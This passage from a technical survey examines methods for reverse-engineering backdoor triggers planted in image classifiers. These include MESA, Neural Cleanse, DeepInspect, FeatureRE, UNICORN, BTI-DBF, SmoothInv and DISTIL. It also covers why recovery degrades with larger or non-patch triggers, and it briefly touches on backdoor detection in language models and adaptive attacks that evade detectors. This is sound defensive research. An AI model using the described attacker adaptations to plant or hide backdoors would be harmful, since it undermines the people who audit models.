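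The intermediate patterns could partly come from the generator. Its output changes continuously with the noise, so it cannot produce two separate groups of patches without also producing some that lie between them. Qiao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 for these plots to ensure that the patches were effective, but the hinge only discourages weak patches.

### What MESA needs

MESA needs clean data. Qiao and colleagues used 8,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images to search for triggers and patch the model, and another 2,000 to evaluate the result. They report no tests with smaller sets or artificial images. The defender also needs the model's weights, as with DeepInspect.

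The defender must also know the trigger's approximate size. In the experiments, MESA used the exact size and shape, and it stamped patches at random positions by the same rule as the attacker. Neural Cleanse and GangSweep do not need the size. If the defender assumed a much larger patch, the test for the target class would be less clear, because a large enough patch can contain a picture of an airplane.

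Each generator was a small network that turned 64 random numbers into the 27 values of a patch through one hidden layer of 512 units. Qiao and colleagues suggest that convolutional generators could produce larger patterns, and that a transparency value for each pixel would let the search cover any shape up to a maximum size. They leave both for future work.

MESA did worse in an independent test on larger triggers. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, ran it on six ImageNet models with 30×30 triggers (2,700 values). MESA's patches had an ASR of 36% to 65%, compared with 59% to 94% for the planted triggers. However, patches the researchers built by hand beat the planted trigger in every model.

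## Why reconstruction gets worse as triggers get larger

MESA's weak results on 30×30 triggers fit a general trend. Several largely independent problems arise as a trigger grows. A random pattern is less likely to work. Estimates of a generator's variety fall far short of the variety a large patch allows. The generator may have too few inputs to produce every pattern that works. Even if the search succeeds, the target class may no longer stand out from the others.

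### Fewer random patterns work

Suppose a model responds to a patch whenever each of its values is in the correct half of the range. If the planted trigger is white, for example, any value from 128 to 255 is close enough. Each value in a random patch is right with probability ½, so all $d$ values are right with probability $2^{-d}$. A 3×3 colour patch has 27 values, so the probability is $2^{-27}$, or one in 134 million. A defender testing 10,000 patches a second could expect to find a working patch in under four hours. For a 16×16 patch, the probability is $2^{-768}$, about one in $10^{231}$, which makes random search impractical.

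These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Real models don't check each value separately, and they may tolerate larger errors in each value when more pixels carry evidence. But a random 16×16 patch would work as often as a random 3×3 patch only if each value could vary over 97.6% of its range.

More plausibly, most of a large patch has no effect on the model's answer. If the answer depends on only 27 of the 768 values, the probability goes back up to 2<sup>-27</sup>. The difficulty of the search therefore depends on how many values affect the answer, which the defender doesn't know in advance.

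The example also leaves out patterns unrelated to the planted trigger. A large patch has room for adversarial perturbations or a small picture of an airplane, and these can work even on a model with no backdoor. Such patterns make functional recovery easier because the search has more ways to succeed, but they make exact recovery harder because more of the successful patterns differ from the planted trigger.

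### Where gradients help and where they vanish

One backward calculation gives gradient descent the slopes for all 768 values, so it doesn't have to find a working patch by luck. If every slope pointed in the right direction and each step moved every value by 2% of its range, 50 steps would be enough for a patch of any size. This best case requires the loss to fall a little whenever one value improves, whatever the other values are.

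In practice, the slopes can be close to zero when the search begins. MESA's loss uses the target class's probability $p_t$ directly. If $f_t$ is the logit for that class, the slope of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial f_t} = p_t\,(1-p_t)$$

This is 0.25 when the probability is ½, but only about 0.000001 when it is one in a million. Adam, the optimiser that Qiao and colleagues use, rescales small gradients, but it scales the combined gradient of the loss, not each term's gradient separately. If the reward for variety has a much larger gradient than the success term, the generator learns to produce varied patches that don't work. Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect use $-\ln p_t$ instead, whose slope is $-(1-p_t)$, or nearly −1 when the probability is one in a million.

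The search is more likely to start badly when the patch is large. In the example above, a random patch has about half its values wrong, or 13 or 14 values for a 3×3 patch and 384 for a 16×16 one. A model that has learned to respond to a large pattern as a whole may barely react when only half the values are right.

The slope of $-\ln p_t$ approaches zero at the other end, when the model is already confident. At a probability of 99.9% it is only −0.001. According to Zhu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse stops in this flat region after finding one of several triggers.

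The same thing could happen within one large trigger. Suppose a 16×16 logo has 256 pixels, and the model is 99.9% confident in "airplane" when only 40 of them are present. Once the search has found those 40, adding the other 216 barely reduces the classification loss, and the size penalty pushes them towards zero. The search would then return only a fragment of the trigger, even if the optimiser worked correctly.

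### A ceiling on measured variety

MESA rewards its generator for the estimated mutual information between the noise and the patches. McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on how high such an estimate can go if it is also to be reliable. Consider any procedure that turns $N$ samples into a lower bound on the mutual information, and suppose the bound is valid at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. With at least 50 samples, the bound it returns is then at most

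$$2\ln N + 5$$

nats with a probability of at least 96%, however large the true value is.

The reason is easiest to see for the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$, where they prove a lower ceiling of $\ln N$. It holds even if the defender knows $P$ exactly and has to sample only from $Q$. Let $\tilde Q$ be a mixture that draws from $Q$ most of the time and from $P$ once in every $N$ draws on average:

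$$\tilde Q = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)Q + \frac1N P$$

The mixture gives every outcome at least $1/N$ of the probability that $P$ gives it, so $D(P\,\|\,\tilde Q)$ is at most $\ln N$. But $N$ draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of including none from $P$, and such a sample is indistinguishable from one drawn from $Q$. A lower bound that is reliable for the mixture must therefore usually stay below $\ln N$ for $Q$ as well, even if the true divergence is in the thousands.

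The limit on mutual information comes from a related argument about entropy. If no patch appears twice in a sample of $N$ patches, the sample is equally consistent with a generator that can produce roughly $N^2$ different patches and one that can produce vastly more. The defender therefore can't safely report an entropy above about $\ln N^2 = 2\ln N$.

For 128 samples, $\ln N$ is about 4.9 nats and $2\ln N+5$ is 14.7. By comparison, the 27 eight-bit values in a 3×3 patch can hold up to 27 × 8 × ln 2, or about 150 nats, and the 768 values in a 16×16 patch can hold up to 4,259. A generator that covered every working patch in the half-range example would have an entropy of 131 nats for the smaller patch and 3,726 for the larger one.

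The figure of 128 is only an example. Qiao and colleagues report it as the batch size for planting and patching backdoors, but don't give one for the trigger search. A generator can produce as many patches as the defender has time for, so the available data does not limit $N$. But the reliable bound grows very slowly with $N$. A bound of 150 nats would take about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> samples, and one of 4,259 nats about 10<sup>924</sup>.

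MESA works on 3×3 patches even though the ceiling is already far too low for them. It requires only a reward that rises as the patches become more varied, not a guaranteed bound, and an estimate without a guarantee can exceed the ceiling.

McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators on pairs of correlated Gaussian vectors, each with 128 values, for which the true mutual information is known. Each estimator received 128 samples per training step. They chose the settings for each one by comparing its final estimate with the right answer, so these are best-case results in nats:

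| True value | InfoNCE | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE estimates can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 4.85 here. MINE, the estimator used in MESA, can exceed that limit, but its estimates reached only a third of the highest true value. It was also highly unstable, and numerical overflow made its estimates completely wrong in other runs.

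Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, explain the instability. MINE has to average $e^T$ over false pairs of patch and noise, where $T$ is the output of its statistics network. When the mutual information $I$ is high, most of this average comes from rare pairs with enormous values, which a batch will usually miss. Song and Ermon prove that, for large batches of $n$ pairs, the variance of the estimate is at least about

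$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{n}$$

even if the network has already learned the ideal function. To keep the standard deviation near 1 nat, a defender would need about 150 pairs at 5 nats, 22,000 at 10 nats, and 10<sup>65</sup> at 150 nats. The last number is also the number of possible 3×3 colour patches, because 150 nats is its logarithm. A different function could give a steadier estimate, but the bound would be looser.

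A low or noisy estimate could still be useful if it ranked generators correctly. Song and Ermon tested one requirement for this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. They estimated the mutual information between an image and its top rows, then between a pair of independent images and the top rows of both. The second estimate should be twice the first. For MINE and similar estimators, the two were about the same unless very few rows were used.

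If MINE behaves this way inside MESA, it is a serious problem for larger triggers. A patch with twice as many independent values should get twice the reward for variety, but it would get little more than the smaller patch. The generator could then leave much of a large patch constant and lose almost no reward. Song and Ermon conclude that optimising these estimates is not necessarily related to optimising mutual information.

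### Newer estimators

The last column of the table shows an estimator that McAllester and Stratos proposed as an alternative. It fits one probability model to the patches and another to the patches given the noise, then subtracts the second entropy estimate from the first. Each estimate is an upper bound on an entropy, and such bounds don't have the logarithmic ceiling. For a fixed model with a bounded loss, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. The Gaussian test was easy for this estimator because the fitted models were Gaussian or close to it.

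Patches from a generator would need more flexible models. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (Ni and Lotz, 2025) uses normalizing flows, which are networks that turn a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps. *InfoBridge* (2025) uses a diffusion process and reports better results than earlier estimators on images and on data with high mutual information.

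Butakov, Semenenko and colleagues (2025), in *FMMI*, train a flow that turns false pairs into true ones, and calculate the mutual information from how much the flow compresses or expands space. They report accurate estimates for high-dimensional data, but their theoretical guarantee is much weaker in high dimensions. With $N$ samples of $d$ values each, the main term in the error bound shrinks only as $N^{-1/(d+5)}$. Halving that term takes about 4 billion times as many samples when $d = 27$, and $2^{773}$ times as many when $d = 768$. The actual error can be far smaller than the bound.

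Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, found that the number of samples needed for a good estimate depends less on the number of values in the data than on the number of independent factors behind them. They generated pairs of vectors with 500 values each and a mutual information of 4 bits. When 10 hidden factors linked the vectors, 256 samples were enough, but with 500 factors, 100,000 samples were not, because each factor carried only 0.008 bits.

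MESA's patches depend on 64 noise values, which is a moderate number of factors, but the mutual information is much higher than in these experiments, where the harder tests used 8 bits (5.5 nats). In those tests, InfoNCE's estimates stopped at 7 bits, the limit for batches of 128. SMILE, a version of MINE that clips $e^T$, greatly overestimated the true value when it had many samples. Adding randomness to SMILE's internal representations made it accurate at 5.5 nats, but the half-range example for a 3×3 patch has 131 nats.

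Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared older and newer estimators in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* and found that none was best overall. They say diffusion-based estimators avoid the theoretical ceiling that affects MINE and InfoNCE at high mutual information, but they still list the need for exponentially many samples as a fundamental barrier, along with sensitivity to small amounts of added noise. This sensitivity matters for MESA because a generator without added noise has infinite mutual information.

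None of these papers trains a trigger generator, which is harder than measuring a fixed dataset because the generator changes at every step and the estimator has to keep up with it. Butakov and colleagues say that diffusion-based estimators need orders of magnitude more samples and computation than other methods. A generator trained to maximise an upper bound on entropy can also raise the bound by producing patches that the probability model fits badly, without making them more varied. Better estimators may make MESA practical for somewhat larger patches, but nobody has shown this yet.

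### Too few noise inputs

MESA's generator has a separate limit that no estimator can fix. It turns 64 noise values into the 27 values of a 3×3 patch. If the defender changed only the output layer, to produce the 768 values of a 16×16 patch, 64 noise values would be too few for the generator to cover the set of working patches.

Suppose a patch has two grey pixels and the generator has a single noise value. As the noise varies, the generator traces a curve through the square of possible patches. The curve may bend many times, but its area is zero. Similarly, a generator with 64 inputs can trace at most a 64-dimensional surface in a 768-dimensional space, which has zero volume there. This holds for networks of the kind MESA uses because each piece of the network is linear or smooth.

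Qiao and colleagues' proof for MESA requires each generator to cover its set of working patches uniformly. A generator with 64 inputs and 768 outputs cannot do this. Every generator's entropy is minus infinity, so none is best, and the weights MESA uses to combine the generators are all zero.

A generator with 64 noise inputs has enough inputs to cover every dimension of a 4×4 colour patch, which has 48 values, but not of a 5×5 patch, which has 75. Adding noise inputs is easy, but the hidden layer also has to grow. Qiao and colleagues use 512 hidden units, which would restrict a 768-value output to at most 512 dimensions even if the generator had thousands of inputs. A defender could fill the missing dimensions by adding random noise to the output, but the variation in those dimensions would not depend on what the generator had learned.

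A generator can still be useful without covering the whole set. To repair the model, the defender needs patches that affect it the same way the planted trigger does, and a 64-dimensional surface may include enough of them. The argument shows only that MESA's guarantee doesn't carry over to larger patches unless the defender also widens the network.

### The target class stops standing out

A defender can fail to identify the target class even with a perfect search. Neural Cleanse looks for a class whose mask is much smaller than those of the other classes, but the mask for a large trigger may not be that small. In the earlier example with ten classes, the smallest mask had a norm of 20 and an anomaly index of 2.25. If that norm were 50, the median and the spread would not change, but the index would fall to 45 / 33.4 = 1.35. DeepInspect's one-sided version of the index would be 1.52. Both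 are below the cutoff of 2.

With these invented norms, Neural Cleanse flags the target class only if its mask is smaller than about 28 pixels. If the search recovered the whole trigger, the method would flag a 5×5 square (25 pixels) but miss a 6×6 square (36 pixels). With an 8×8 square, the target class would no longer have the smallest mask, because its norm would be 64 and one of the clean classes has a norm of 60.

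This problem affects only tests that compare sizes. GangSweep avoids it by measuring how consistently a pattern works on different images and how it changes the logits.

### What size and transparency tests found

Zhu and colleagues tested both methods on traffic-sign models backdoored with a Firefox logo of increasing size. An index above 2 means that the method flags the target class:

| Logo size | Share of the image | GangSweep index | Neural Cleanse index |
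|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1.6% | 8.66 | 2.56 |
| 8×8 | 6.3% | 5.91 | 2.21 |
| 12×12 | 14% | 8.47 | 1.8 |
| 16×16 | 25% | 2.55 | 1.6 |

Neural Cleanse's index falls steadily as the trigger grows, and drops below the cutoff between 8×8 and 12×12. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to lost contrast, because a larger trigger has a norm closer to those of the clean classes. GangSweep detects all four triggers, but its index at 16×16 is only just above the cutoff. GangSweep's index doesn't fall steadily, since the 12×12 logo scores higher than the 8×8 one. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs.

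The test changes the logo's appearance as well as its size. A 4×4 logo is little more than a coloured blob, while a 16×16 one has recognisable detail, so the model may learn a different kind of feature.

They also stretched the logo over the whole image and varied its transparency:

| Transparency | GangSweep index | Neural Cleanse index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.47 | 5.47 |
| 0.2 | 6.75 | 3.06 |
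| 0.4 | 3.35 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.10 | 1.6 |

GangSweep again detects every trigger, though barely at the highest transparency. Neural Cleanse misses the two most transparent triggers, and at a transparency of 0.2 it also flags a clean class.

Its result at 0.1 is surprising if a trigger's area determines whether it is detected. A nearly opaque logo over a whole 32×32 image corresponds to a mask with a norm of up to about 920, far above the norm needed for most clean classes. But Neural Cleanse gave this model an index of 5.47, higher than for the 4×4 logo. The search must have found a much smaller pattern with the same effect, so the model was probably responding to only part of the logo.

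A more transparent logo may prevent this. It changes each pixel less, so the model has to combine weak evidence from many pixels, and no small part of the logo is enough to activate the backdoor. If so, the size of the planted trigger matters less than how widely the model's response is spread across it. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. One test would be to delete parts of the logo and measure the attack success rate (ASR).

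Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with plain squares of different sizes, also on traffic signs. DeepInspect detected the backdoor at every size. Neural Cleanse missed the 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 squares, and its index tended to fall as the squares grew.

The two misses at large sizes agree with Zhu and colleagues' results. The miss at 2×2 does not, since the smallest trigger should stand out most. Neural Cleanse had to use images from model inversion in this test, which may have affected its results at any size. Although DeepInspect had a perfect score, Chen and colleagues list large triggers as future work.

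A plain square is also an easier test than its number of values suggests. A 16×16 white square has 768 values, but they are all the same, so it can be described much more briefly than a multicoloured pattern, and a model may respond to any white area of roughly the right size.

Both sets of tests measure whether the defender finds the target class, not how closely the recovered patterns resemble the planted triggers, so they can't show whether exact recovery gets worse as triggers get larger.

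### The cost of a full-size generator

A pattern covering a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. Chen and colleagues say that a generator for images this large needs more layers and is "prohibitively costly and unstable" to train. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, trigger inversion in general often needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning to produce meaningful patterns.

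DeepInspect addresses this problem by searching a smaller space with an auto-encoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress images and restore them. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. DeepInspect trains this pair on the images it extracted from the suspect model, then puts the decoder between the generator and the suspect model. The generator now produces only a code, the decoder expands it into a full-size pattern, and the defender adds this pattern to an image as before.

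Chen and colleagues used the auto-encoder for their 1,000-class model and both face-recognition models. They say Neural Cleanse can't use the auto-encoder in the same way because it searches for a mask and a pattern separately.

The smaller space may not contain the planted trigger. If the code has 1,000 numbers, the decoder can produce at most a 1,000-dimensional surface in the space of 150,528 values. Training also pushes this surface towards patterns that resemble the extracted images, which have some colour everywhere. A trigger added to an image is usually very different. A small square, for example, is a pattern that is zero over most of the image and changes abruptly at the square's edges. A decoder trained on whole images may blur those edges or add faint colour elsewhere. It may also fail to produce fine, noise-like triggers, because an auto-encoder tends to discard detail that it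 can't compress.

Model inversion may happen to reproduce some planted triggers in the images it extracts for the target class, which would give the auto-encoder examples to learn from. Chen and colleagues don't test for this or compare the decoder's patterns with the planted triggers.

The restriction didn't prevent detection in their experiments. The three models with the auto-encoder had the highest deviation factors in the main tests, between 3.82 and 6.91. The decoder could evidently produce patterns that worked as triggers, which is enough for functional recovery. Diffusion models can also restrict the search, but it is again unclear which triggers the restriction leaves out.

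### When part of a trigger is enough

A defender who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor may not need the whole trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to search for text triggers, which are words or phrases, by building up a phrase to a maximum length the defender chooses. If that limit is too short, the search may find only part of the planted phrase, but the paper argues that this may still be enough for reliable detection.

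*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes naming the trigger as harder than detecting the backdoor. Its method uses a model's weights to score possible triggers. To detect a backdoor, the defender only has to check whether the model's highest score exceeds the highest score from a set of clean models. This test flagged every backdoored model in the study.

It also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, with scores 5% and 6% above the threshold. The original false-alarm rate came from models trained with a single recipe, and the paper recommends using a normalised score instead. Detection may therefore be easier than recovery, but it still depends on suitable clean models for comparison.

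The pattern is similar for images. Tao and colleagues detected backdoors that warp the whole image, even though their search could only find compact patches. Zhu and colleagues' nearly opaque logo suggests that a model can respond to a small part of a very large trigger, which gives the search an easier target than the planted trigger.

The same behaviour makes exact recovery harder. Suppose the model responds to only 40 pixels of a 256-pixel logo, so changing the other 216 doesn't affect its output. A search that scores patterns by the model's output can find the 40 pixels, but it can't recover the other 216 because every version of them gets the same score. A better optimiser or more computing power would not help. The defender might recognise the logo from the recovered part and guess the rest, but that information would come from outside the model.

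## Narrowing the search with feature constraints and diffusion models

A defender can also build outside information into the search by making assumptions about what triggers look like or how a model represents them. Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger is a small, fixed pattern of pixels. This rules out a huge number of useless patterns, but also several kinds of trigger that attackers use. Later methods instead make assumptions about the features inside the network or about what images in general look like.

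### Triggers that are not patches

A mask and a pattern put the same colours in the same places on every image. Several attacks don't work that way.

WaNet warps the image by moving its pixels very slightly, so the change in color at any position depends on the picture. A stretch of clear sky stays the same, but a white pixel at the edge of a wing may turn blue.

BppAttack reduces the number of brightness levels in an image. With eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 255, the closest level to both 100 and 120 is 109. A pixel with a value of 100 in one image and 120 in another therefore becomes 9 units brighter in the first and 11 units darker in the second, so no single pattern can produce both changes.

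Instagram-style photo filters change colour and contrast across the whole image. A mask can imitate some tints, but it can't increase contrast. If a pixel has the value 100 in one image and 150 in another, stamping both with a mask value of $m$ leaves a difference of $50(1-m)$, which is never more than 50.

In the input-aware attack, a network generates a different pattern for each image, ideally one that fails on all other images. This defeats a search for a single pattern that works on every image. It should also weaken GangSweep's persistence test, which checks whether a pattern made for one image works on others.

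A mask-based search may still find a fixed pattern that partly activates some of these backdoors. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models backdoored with patch, photo-filter, warp and BppAttack triggers. The original triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. The recovered patterns had attack success rates of 92% for a patch, 64% to 74% for three photo filters, 62% for the WaNet warp and 56% for BppAttack.

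### FeatureRE: fixing a few of the features

A trigger that works on every image has to override whatever else the image contains. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a constraint on the network's internal features. Suppose a layer outputs 500 numbers, and the trigger sets 25 of them to particular values. If the model then predicts "airplane" whatever the other 475 are, the trigger's features are independent of the rest, or "orthogonal" in the paper's terms. All the layer outputs with those 25 values form a flat surface, which the researchers call a hyperplane, in the 500-dimensional space.

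Their method, FeatureRE, cuts the network at its last convolutional layer. Let $h(x)$ be the list of features at that point and $g$ the rest of the network. The defender searches for a mask $u$ over the features and for a network $F$ that turns a clean image into one with the trigger:

$$\min_{F,\,u}\ L\Big(g\big((1-u)\odot h(x) + u\odot v\big),\,t\Big), \qquad v = \operatorname{mean}_x\big[u\odot h(F(x))\big]$$

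Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The formula resembles the one for stamping a patch, but it overwrites features instead of pixels. Because $F$ can treat every image differently, the trigger can be a warp, a filter or a pattern that varies from image to image.

FeatureRE limits this search in three ways. $F$ may change each image only slightly, the mask may cover at most 5% of the features, and the masked features must be nearly the same across all the altered images. The last limit expresses the orthogonality assumption. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if overwriting the features makes the model assign more than 80% of the images to the class under investigation.

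FeatureRE needs ten clean images per class, and its accuracy drops sharply with fewer. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of four trigger types on CIFAR-10. FeatureRE correctly classified 98% of the models for patches, 93% for both filters and warps, and 95% for input-aware triggers. In the same tests, DeepInspect, which adds one pattern to every image, detected all 20 models with patches but only 4 to 11 for each of the other types.

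An attacker who knows about the assumption can try to break it. The researchers trained models with an extra penalty that pushed the trigger's features to depend on the rest of the image, and FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. The penalty also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a user might notice, and the planted trigger's ASR from nearly 100% to 93.7%.

### UNICORN: learning where the mask belongs

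A trigger that no mask can describe in pixels may have a simple mask in another representation. Suppose a filter turns everything orange. If the defender converts each image from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, the filter simply overwrites the hue. UNICORN searches for a suitable conversion together with the mask and pattern. If $\varphi$ is the conversion and $\varphi^{-1}$ reverses it, the altered image is

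$$\tilde x = \varphi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\varphi(x) + m\odot\Delta\big)$$

If $\varphi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. UNICORN uses one neural network for $\varphi$ and another for its inverse, and minimises the classification loss $L(f(\tilde x),t)$ over the mask, the pattern and both networks.

Converting an image and converting it back must nearly reproduce it, and the mask may cover at most 10% of the converted image. The altered image must also look like the original according to SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity. The final constraint, which is close to FeatureRE's, requires the model to still predict the target class when the defender combines a tenth of the features from an altered image with the remaining features of a different, clean image.

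Using ten clean images per class, UNICORN recovered triggers with an average attack success rate of 95.6% across eight attacks. In a test on one type of network, removing the feature constraint lowered the average from 94.3% to 64.6%.

A high attack success rate (ASR) is weaker evidence of a backdoor here than it is for a small patch, because two networks that can redraw an image can change a model's answer in many ways, even if the model has no backdoor.

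### BTI-DBF: separating the benign features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN both look for the backdoor's features without knowing the target class, so they have to repeat the search for each class. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start from what a defender with clean images does know, which is how the model should classify them. Their method, BTI-DBF, finds the features that the model needs for correct answers and treats the rest as suspicious:

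$$\min_{u}\ \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[L\big(g(u\odot h(x)),\,y\big) - L\big(g((1-u)\odot h(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The model should be right when it uses only the features selected by $u$, and wrong when it uses only the others. The defender then trains a generator $G$ that makes small changes to an image, leaving the selected features alone and changing the others as much as possible:

$$\min_{G}\ \sum_{x} \Big[\big\lVert u\odot\big(h(x)-h(G(x))\big)\big\rVert - \big\lVert(1-u)\odot\big(h(x)-h(G(x))\big)\big\rVert\Big]$$

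Because neither formula contains a target class, one search covers all classes. The defender then identifies the target by running the generated images through the model and taking the class it predicts most often. On CIFAR-10, the search took about a minute, while UNICORN took more than 20 times as long.

BTI-DBF uses more data than the other two methods. The defender has 5% of the clean training images, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. With these, Xu, Huang and colleagues identified the target class in at least 98% of trials for each of six attacks. In the same tests, FeatureRE identified it in only 16% to 22% of trials on warps, input-aware triggers and BppAttack, far below the detection accuracy reported in its own paper.

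BTI-DBF in turn did worse when another group tested it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, trained 20 CIFAR-10 models for each type of trigger and counted how many each method flagged as backdoored:

| Models (20 of each) | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with mask penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch | 20 | 14 | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| Blended image | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 20 |
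| Warp (WaNet) | 11 | 15 | 20 | 7 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 15 | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| Fewer brightness levels (BppAttack) | 0 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 20 |

The original BTI-DBF missed most of the patches and every blended trigger, which are the oldest and simplest kinds. Xu, Liu and colleagues trace this to the mask, whose size the objective doesn't limit. The search can therefore select every feature as benign and leave none for the backdoor. The generator's loss is then lowest when it leaves the image unchanged, so the method recovers nothing. The objective also rewards leftover features that produce wrong answers, so this collapse isn't inevitable, and it evidently didn't happen with BppAttack. Adding a penalty on the mask's size, as Neural Cleanse does, fixed most of the problem.

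FeatureRE and UNICORN also caught fewer of the patches than Neural Cleanse. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a patch leaves a weaker trace in the last layer's features than a warp does, so methods that look for strong, clearly separate features can overlook it. UNICORN's flexibility also led it to flag 20 of 60 clean models across three types of network, while Neural Cleanse flagged none.

The two groups' patching results showed a similar gap. Retraining with BTI-DBF's images reduced the ASR of a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 to 7.9% in Xu, Huang and colleagues' tests, but left it at 100% in Xu, Liu and colleagues' tests. BTI-DBF's second defence is a network that removes triggers from incoming images, but *REFINE* (2025) argues that cleaning inputs through trigger inversion has intrinsic limitations.

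Masks are still used for newer kinds of model. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) search for a mask and a pattern in CLIP, which matches images with text and has no fixed list of classes to scan. They first guess the target by finding a perturbation that disrupts the model's answers on all images and checking which answer becomes more common.

### SmoothInv: one image and a smoothed classifier

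With a single photograph, a search tends to settle on an adversarial perturbation. Sun and Kolter, in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023), avoid this by changing the classifier the search runs against. SmoothInv makes $N$ copies of the input, adds different Gaussian noise $\delta_i$ to each, and averages the model's class probabilities:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x+\delta_i), \qquad \delta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

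The defender then looks for a perturbation $p$ of limited size that makes the smoothed classifier predict the target class:

$$\min_{\lVert p\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\ -\ln \bar f_t(x+p)$$

The method uses no mask and limits only the perturbation's overall norm. A typical adversarial perturbation depends on a precise combination of tiny changes, which the noise disrupts, but the method assumes that the trigger survives. On an ImageNet model with a planted pattern of nine pixels, the trigger's ASR was still 95% at a noise level of 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

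Sun and Kolter tested SmoothInv on four models with patch triggers, using 40 noisy copies. From a single image, it found patterns with an average attack success rate between 88% and 99.5%. The same search without smoothing reached 36% to 85%, and Neural Cleanse at most 16%.

However, the evaluation used more than one real image. For each starting image, the researchers ran eight combinations of noise level and size limit and reported the pattern with the highest attack success rate. To find the target class, they checked which class's pattern also worked on other clean images. A defender following this procedure would need more real images for both steps.

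The reconstruction may not need a photograph. When Sun and Kolter started from a plain white or plain black image on the nine-pixel model, the recovered patterns had an ASR of 100%, compared with 82% and 75% for two photographs with varied backgrounds. They show this for only one model, but it suggests that smoothing partly serves the same purpose as the varied set of images in Neural Cleanse.

The recovered patterns often resemble the planted ones in colour and position, but they can't always be identical. In one model, the planted polygon changes an image by an average norm of 47.5, while the search allowed at most 10. For another model, the recovered patterns worked on 88% of images and the planted trigger on 54%. Sun and Kolter restrict the method to patches and make no claim about warps or filters.

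### How DISTIL steers a diffusion model

*DISTIL*, by Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, constrains the search with a diffusion model that is unrelated to the suspect model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to ordinary pictures, so it can start from pure noise and turn it into a picture in many small steps. DISTIL uses GLIDE, an existing diffusion model trained on about 64 million images, and doesn't train it further.

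The defender picks a source class $s$, such as "truck", and a possible target class $t$, such as "airplane". They start from a random array $x_{50}$ and take 50 steps. At step $n$, the diffusion model proposes an average $\mu(x_n)$ and a spread $\Sigma(x_n)$ for the next, slightly less noisy image. DISTIL moves the average:

$$\tilde\mu_n = \mu(x_n) \;+\; \Sigma(x_n)\,\nabla_{\!x_n}\ln\frac{f_t(x_n)}{f_s(x_n)} \;+\; \lambda\,\eta_n$$

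It then draws the next image from a normal distribution with this average and the original spread. The middle term uses the suspect model's probabilities for the two classes, $f_t$ and $f_s$, to push each image towards "airplane" and away from "truck".

The logarithm of the ratio avoids the vanishing slopes that affect other losses. A classifier computes both probabilities from logits and divides by the same total. That total cancels in the ratio, so the logarithm equals the "airplane" logit minus the "truck" logit. Its slope with respect to the "airplane" logit is always 1, even when the predicted probability of "airplane" is close to 0 or 1.

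The last term adds random numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. As in SmoothInv, the noise should disrupt adversarial perturbations but not triggers. In the *DISTIL* supplement, the noise is strongest at the start and fades as the image forms.

The result $x_0$ becomes a candidate trigger if the suspect model assigns it to the target class with a probability of about 95%. Otherwise the defender starts again, up to five times. No step so far uses a real image.

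### What an image prior leaves out

*DISTIL* describes its search as taking place in the diffusion model's latent space, but its formula feeds $x_n$ directly to the classifier. This means $x_n$ has as many values as an image, so the trigger dimension doesn't shrink. DeepInspect's auto-encoder limits the search to patterns its decoder can produce, while a diffusion model adds fresh randomness at every step and could in principle produce any pattern.

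What changes is how likely each pattern is. If $p(x)$ is the probability density that the diffusion model gives an image, the guided steps roughly favour images in proportion to

$$p(x)\,\frac{f_t(x)}{f_s(x)}$$

An adversarial perturbation may have a very high ratio, but it looks like static, so its $p(x)$ is tiny. A solid green polygon looks far more like an ordinary picture, so its $p(x)$ is higher. Here $p(x)$ is an image prior, an assumption about what images look like that doesn't depend on the suspect model. It helps most when a search over all pixels would otherwise end at an adversarial perturbation.

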